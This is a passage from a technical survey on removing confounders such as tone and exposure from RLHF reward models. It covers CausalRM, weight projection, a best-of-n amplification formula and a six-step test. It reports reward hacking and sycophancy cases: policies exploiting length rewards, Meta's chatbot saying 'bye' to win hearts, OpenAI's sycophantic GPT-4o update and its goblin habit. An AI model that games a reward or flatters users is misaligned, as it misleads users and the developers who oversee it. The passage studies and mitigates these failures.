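The model has to penalize cheerful answers to offset the reward it gives good ones. Conditioning on exposure would give the correct weights, 1 and 0.

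### Splitting the representation without labels

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to do without attribute labels. Their model, CausalRM, takes the internal state h that an ordinary reward model would score and divides it into two shorter lists of numbers, c and n. The score depends only on c, which is meant to hold what people care about. The other list, n, is meant to hold the rest. The loss has five terms:

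loss = L_pref + λ₁K_c + λ₂L_rec + λ₃K_n − λ₄L_adv.

- L_pref is the usual preference loss, calculated from c alone. It makes c useful for predicting people's choices.
- K_c is a charge for storing information in c. The model describes c as a normal distribution, and K_c measures how far that is from a standard one that would be the same for every text. Details that don't help prediction enough to cover the charge should drop out.
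- L_rec is the error made when a small network rebuilds h from c and n together. Without it, the model could throw information away instead of sorting it.
- K_n is the same charge for n.
- L_adv is the error of a second predictor, which tries to guess people's choices from n. The predictor learns to make this error small. Because of the minus sign, the rest of the model learns to make it large, which drives anything that predicts preferences out of n.

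The weights λ₁ to λ₄ set the importance of each term.

This loss does not distinguish a real cause of approval from something that merely accompanies it. In the running example, a cheerful tone predicts votes, so the first term wrongly pushes it into c and the last term wrongly pushes it out of n. The penalty on c may remove a weak correlate of approval, but it would also remove a weak sign of quality.

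CausalRM nevertheless did well in a test with a planted phrase. Yang and colleagues put "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of preferred responses and 20% of rejected ones, then tested the models on data where the phrase was equally common in both. An ordinary reward model was 11.4 percentage points less accurate than the same model trained on clean data, while CausalRM lost only 1.7 points. The loss function doesn't explain why, since the phrase predicted the training labels. A fixed phrase may add too little information to offset the penalty for using it once the model can judge the rest of the answer.

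CausalRM's accuracy was 72.3% on ordinary dialogue data from the same source as its training data, compared with 70.6% for the ordinary model. On the Stanford Human Preferences data, the only dialogue test based on votes, CausalRM scored 53.9% and the ordinary model scored 54.2%. CausalRM therefore showed no gain on the test where exposure is most likely to matter.

### Editing a finished reward model

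A developer who can't retrain the reward model may still be able to change the weights w that turn its internal state h into a score, w·h. The developer can collect pairs of texts that differ only in tone, average the differences between their internal states, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction v that represents tone. Replacing w with

w − (w·v)v

makes the score ignore any movement along v.

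If h contained only quality and tone, with weights of 1 and 0.4, v would be (0, 1) and the new weights would be 1 and 0. The correction takes a few hundred pairs and almost no computation, and the developer can undo it. But someone has to know that tone is the problem. The correction also removes all the credit for tone, including any part that readers value, unless the developer subtracts only a fraction of (w·v)v.

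If the texts chosen as cheerful examples are also better written, v will point partly towards quality. With v = (0.6, 0.8), the new weights are 0.45 for quality and −0.34 for tone, so the reward model penalizes cheerfulness.

Some biases depend on a combination of attributes and don't lie along a single direction. Suppose a reward model adds a point for a cheerful tone when the answer agrees with the user, and subtracts one for the same tone when it disagrees. The internal state may represent "cheerful agreement" separately from cheerfulness. If half the example texts agree with the user, the bonus and penalty cancel in the average, and removing v leaves the bonus in place, so a policy could still gain a point by agreeing cheerfully. The developer would find this only by testing tone and agreement together.

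### How the methods compare with conditioning

Conditioning is the only method here that uses a record of exposure to estimate how much of a text's success came from its audience. It is the best choice when that record is accurate and the data have enough overlap. Without such a record, pairs matched on posting time are a sensible starting point for vote data, because their assumptions are easy to state and partly testable. Edited answers suit attributes of the text itself, especially if people judge a sample of them.

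| Method | Attribute needed in training? | Attribute needed at scoring? | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | Yes, for each text | Yes, at a fixed reference value | Noisy records or poor overlap leave part of the bias |
| Posts matched on time (Hessel and colleagues) | Posting time, to choose pairs | No | The author's following still affects the labels, and most data is lost |
| Later comment won (Stanford) | Posting order, to choose pairs | No | The model learns to favor wording typical of late comments |
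| Shared profile and view threshold (Isajanyan and colleagues) | View counts, to choose examples | No | Popular items may still have had far more views |
| Borrowed answers (Liu and colleagues) | No | No | Virtues that suit every prompt lose credit |
| Answers edited for quality (Srivastava and colleagues) | No, but the developer needs a list of good qualities | No | A language model's idea of quality replaces readers' |
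| Penalty on group differences (Wang and colleagues) | Yes | No | The wrong version can reduce accuracy or leave the bias |
| Removing information (Li and colleagues) | Yes | No | Good qualities that accompany the attribute lose credit |
| Split representation (Yang and colleagues) | No | No | A feature that predicts votes for the wrong reason may stay |
| Removing a direction after training | Only for a small set of examples | No | The direction may include quality or miss a combined effect |

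## Testing whether optimised text over-produces the attribute

In the running example, conditioning on a record of exposure that was half noise reduced the weight on a cheerful tone from 0.40 to 0.23, against a weight of 1 on quality. The remaining weight matters more than its size suggests, because readers see the policy's highest-scoring outputs rather than a random sample, and selecting for a high score exaggerates whatever the score rewards.

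The best-of-16 example in the first section extends to any weight w on tone. The reward model scores each candidate by q + wt, where quality q and tone t are again independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + w²), and the highest of 16 is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The correlation between tone and score is w/√(1 + w²), so the winner's tone is above the candidates' average by

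1.77 × w/√(1 + w²).

A weight of 0.40 gives a shift of 1.77 × 0.40/1.077 = 0.66 standard deviations, as before. A weight of 0.23 gives about 0.39, calculated from unrounded figures. The table shows how the shift grows with the number of candidates.

| Candidates per prompt | Average top score, in standard deviations | Rise in tone with a weight of 0.40 | Rise in tone with a weight of 0.23 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
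| 4 | 1.03 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 0.87 | 0.52 |

A small shift in the average can cause a large change at the extremes. If readers find the most cheerful 5% of candidates gushing, then about 10% of the best-of-16 winners will be gushing when the weight is 0.23, and about 15% when it is 0.40.

Over-control can do more damage than no control. In the earlier example where the developer controlled for an answer's score after an hour, readable quality had a weight of 0.43 and tone a weight of −0.29. Best-of-16 would lower average tone by 0.98 standard deviations in that case, whereas it would have raised tone by 0.43 standard deviations without any control.

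The correct shift can be nonzero. If readers value a cheerful tone at 0.2 votes per unit, best-of-16 selection with a perfect reward model would raise tone by 0.35. Only a larger rise would be over-generation.

Real candidates needn't follow a normal distribution, but Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a formula that doesn't require one. For a single prompt, best-of-n changes an attribute's rate by

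n × Cov(g, Uⁿ⁻¹),

where g is 1 if an output has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't, and U is the share of the policy's outputs that score no higher than this one. For example, suppose 30% of outputs agree with a user's mistake, and that these outputs beat 60% of all outputs on average. The covariance for n = 2 is 0.3 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.03, so the rate rises by 6 percentage points, to 36%.

When n is large, Uⁿ⁻¹ is close to zero for all but the highest-scoring outputs. An attribute that lowers the score on average can therefore become more common under strong selection if a few of the outputs that have it score extremely well. A test at one low value of n would not detect this increase.

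Shapira and colleagues also tested the prediction on factual questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. They generated 128 responses to each question, instructing the model to agree with the user in half and correct the user in the other half, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. When they ran best-of-n, sycophancy rose with n on those prompts and fell on the others. Averaging over all the prompts could hide both changes. These results concern agreement, but the formula also applies to tone.

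### A test in six steps

New text has no popularity to measure, so the developer has to test for features that correlated with exposure in the training data, such as cheerfulness or slang. They can also train a classifier to predict an author's following from the text alone, then check whether optimization raises the predictions. Some increase may be welcome if popular authors also write better.

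1. Choose the prompts and the classifier before optimization, and don't change them. Include requests where the attribute would be out of place, such as bug reports if the attribute is warmth. Rare habits need many prompts. With one output per prompt, 2,000 prompts would usually be enough to distinguish a rate of 0.7% from one of 2%, but 500 would not.
2. Sample outputs before and after optimization with the same settings. For best-of-n, draw 64 outputs per prompt once and calculate the result for every smaller n from their scores.
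3. Plot the attribute's rate against the strength of optimization. This can be n, the KL divergence from the starting policy or the weight on the reward. Plot the average, the spread and the share of extreme texts, and repeat the plot for each kind of request.
4. Compare the results with text that people prefer. Show raters pairs of outputs from the starting policy, without votes or authors' names, and record how often the winners have the attribute. Then let the reward model choose from the same pairs. Take the majority verdict of several raters to reduce noise.
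5. Repeat the optimization at other reference values. If the developer normally scores text as if 2,000 people had seen it, they could also try 100 and 50,000.
6. Have raters compare outputs from before and after optimization that match on the attribute. If they see no improvement when tone is equal, much of the gain in reward probably came from tone.

The developer can then read the results together:

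| Pattern | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The attribute keeps rising beyond its level in preferred text, and raters see little improvement in matched outputs | Under-control |
| The attribute falls below its level in preferred text, or its spread shrinks, and raters miss it | Over-control |
| The attribute stays near its level in preferred text, and matched outputs improve | The control is about right |
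| The curves differ between reference values | The attribute's value depends on exposure, so the choice of reference value matters |

No single curve is enough to diagnose over-production, because the starting policy may be colder than people like, in which case a rise in warmth is an improvement.

If the test finds under-control, one remedy is to subtract a fixed number of points whenever an output has the attribute. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest such penalty that keeps the attribute at its starting rate and prove that it changes the optimized policy as little as possible, but they did not train a policy with it. The starting rate is a sensible limit for agreement with false claims, but not for warmth that readers want more of.

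### A reward for length alone

An early experiment shows why step 6 is necessary. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) trained policies on three datasets and measured how much of the improvement came from longer answers. It then replaced the learned reward model with a formula that measured only how close an answer was to a target length. The win rates below are against the starting model.

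| | WebGPT | StackExchange | RLCD |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Source of preferences | Paid raters | Votes | Generated automatically |
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the gain in reward that remained at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
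| Win rate with the length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

In the WebGPT column, the longer answer had won only 55.7% of the time, yet training more than doubled the average length. Among answers of similar length, the reward hardly improved.

The judges were language models, which may favor long answers, but that can't be the whole explanation. Choosing the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, and the length-only policy's WebGPT answers averaged just 118 tokens. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty prevented repetitive padding, so the policy had to reach the target length with more descriptive text. The models were small and are now old, so the figures are more useful as a warning about the evaluation method than as an estimate for current systems.

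The StackExchange data also shows that a fall below the starting level doesn't prove over-control. Singhal and colleagues balanced the pairs so that longer and shorter answers won equally often. The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.55 to −0.09, and the average answer was 148 tokens long under the new policy, compared with 203 for the starting model. The judges still preferred the new policy's answers to the standard policy's 57% of the time.

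The balanced reward model was less accurate on held-out pairs, at 61.9% compared with 70%. In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts also got mostly worse policies from the more accurate reward model.

### Rewarding hearts and thumbs-up

Users of Meta's chatbot can react to a message with a heart, and about 0.1% of messages receive one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these hearts. They then trained three policies with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on the predicted hearts, and tested them on live users. Each policy answered at least a million prompts. The helpfulness scores in the table come from a separate reward model.

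| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The responses also scored as more positive on a sentiment classifier and had more exclamation marks. Their length changed by no more than 2%. Han and colleagues had checked in advance that the heart score correlated only weakly with length.

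Only the third policy obviously exploited the reward, sometimes saying goodbye at every turn. But the second policy's rate of "bye" had already nearly tripled, so plotting the rate would have revealed the problem earlier than reading transcripts.

The likely cause is a confounder. Users often give a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The end of the conversation leads to both the heart and the goodbye, but the policy can say goodbye at any point. The two policies trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Conditioning the reward model on whether the user was already leaving might have helped, but Han and colleagues did not test this. The reward model's input included up to ten earlier turns, so it already had some of this information, though evidently not enough to prevent the excess goodbyes.

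More hearts from live users can't show that the policy is using the right amount of cheerfulness, because it was trained to get them. OpenAI had a similar problem with its 2025 update of GPT-4o. OpenAI believes the changes, including a new signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, weakened the influence of its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update did well in standard tests and a small group of users liked it, so OpenAI launched it even though some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI began adding one after withdrawing the update.

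OpenAI's test of user approval would probably have favored the update even with more people. OpenAI could have measured the attribute directly by giving the policy a fixed set of prompts containing users' mistakes and counting how often it agreed with them.

### A reward for one personality that changed the others

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a policy that learned a habit in one setting and used it elsewhere. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and mentions of "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in metaphors. The increase didn't look alarming at first, but it was much larger by GPT-5.4, and OpenAI traced it to "Nerdy", one of several personalities that users could select.

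Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. Goblin mentions under Nerdy rose by 3,881% from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, according to PC Gamer.

The personality's instructions asked for playful language, which explains some of the mentions of goblins. To look for another cause, OpenAI compared outputs for the same task with and without the creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. Nobody had intended this, and the words had presumably accompanied the playful style that the reward was meant to recognize.

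OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. Yet as training increased the use of creature words under those instructions, their use rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the instructions. The same weights produce every personality, and the reward did not penalize mentions of goblins in the other personalities.

Later training can spread a habit. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward favors some playful outputs containing goblins, the policy writes more of them, and developers then use its outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins, gremlins and other overused creatures such as raccoons and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did.

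OpenAI's own account includes no comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the Nerdy reward. The parallel increases are good evidence of transfer, but they don't show how much came directly from reinforcement learning and how much from reused outputs.

The case matters for any developer who makes a reward depend on a condition, such as rewarding warmth in letters while controlling for it in technical answers, as suggested in an earlier section. Even if the reward model keeps those two rules separate, the policy may learn to write warmer bug reports. The developer should plot warmth in both kinds of text and search the outputs for unwanted habits before reusing them as training data.

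OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward that favored goblins and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, as a temporary fix. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which bans mentions of creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. Such an instruction can hide a habit that remains in the weights, so a developer should also test the policy without it.

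### Summaries that lose their feeling

The policy that wrote about wedding parties became too positive, but training can also make text too neutral. In *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) trained two language models, with seven and eight billion parameters, to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. They then measured the variance of the summaries' sentiment scores, which falls when strongly positive and strongly negative summaries become rarer.

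| Training | KL penalty | Variance of sentiment | Change from starting model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting model | – | 0.210 | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.05 | 0.184 | −12% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.10 | 0.121 | −42% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.20 | 0.073 | −65% |

They summarize the reduction as 30–40%, although none of these three results is in that range. Direct preference optimization also reduced the variance, by a reported 20% to 33%. Three people rated 50 pairs of summaries and found those from reinforcement learning more neutral.

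A developer who measures only average sentiment could miss a policy that tones down angry and delighted summaries equally, because the average stays the same. The developer should also compare each summary with its source, because a neutral summary of a neutral article is correct.

Krasitskii and colleagues blame the KL penalty, but their own results make this doubtful. A stronger penalty should have kept the policy closer to the starting model and brought the variance back towards 0.210, but it took the variance further away. They also say that the penalty accounts for about 82% of the training pressure against emotional words. That figure is the negative share of the penalty's own effect on those words, not the penalty's share of the total suppression. By the same measure, the reward model's effect was 58% negative, so it may have contributed too.

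Another paper, *Multilingual Sentiment Aware Text Summarization A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Consistency Maintenance* (2026), also reports a drift towards neutral summaries and attributes this to the KL penalty. It proposes a remedy with the same name, sentiment-aware KL regularization, so the paper may not be independent confirmation.

A simple check would be to make the penalty so strong that the policy can barely change. If the variance still fell, the problem would be in the training code or the measurement. If the variance returned to 0.210, the developer could weaken the penalty in small steps to find the strength at which the summaries start to lose their emotion.
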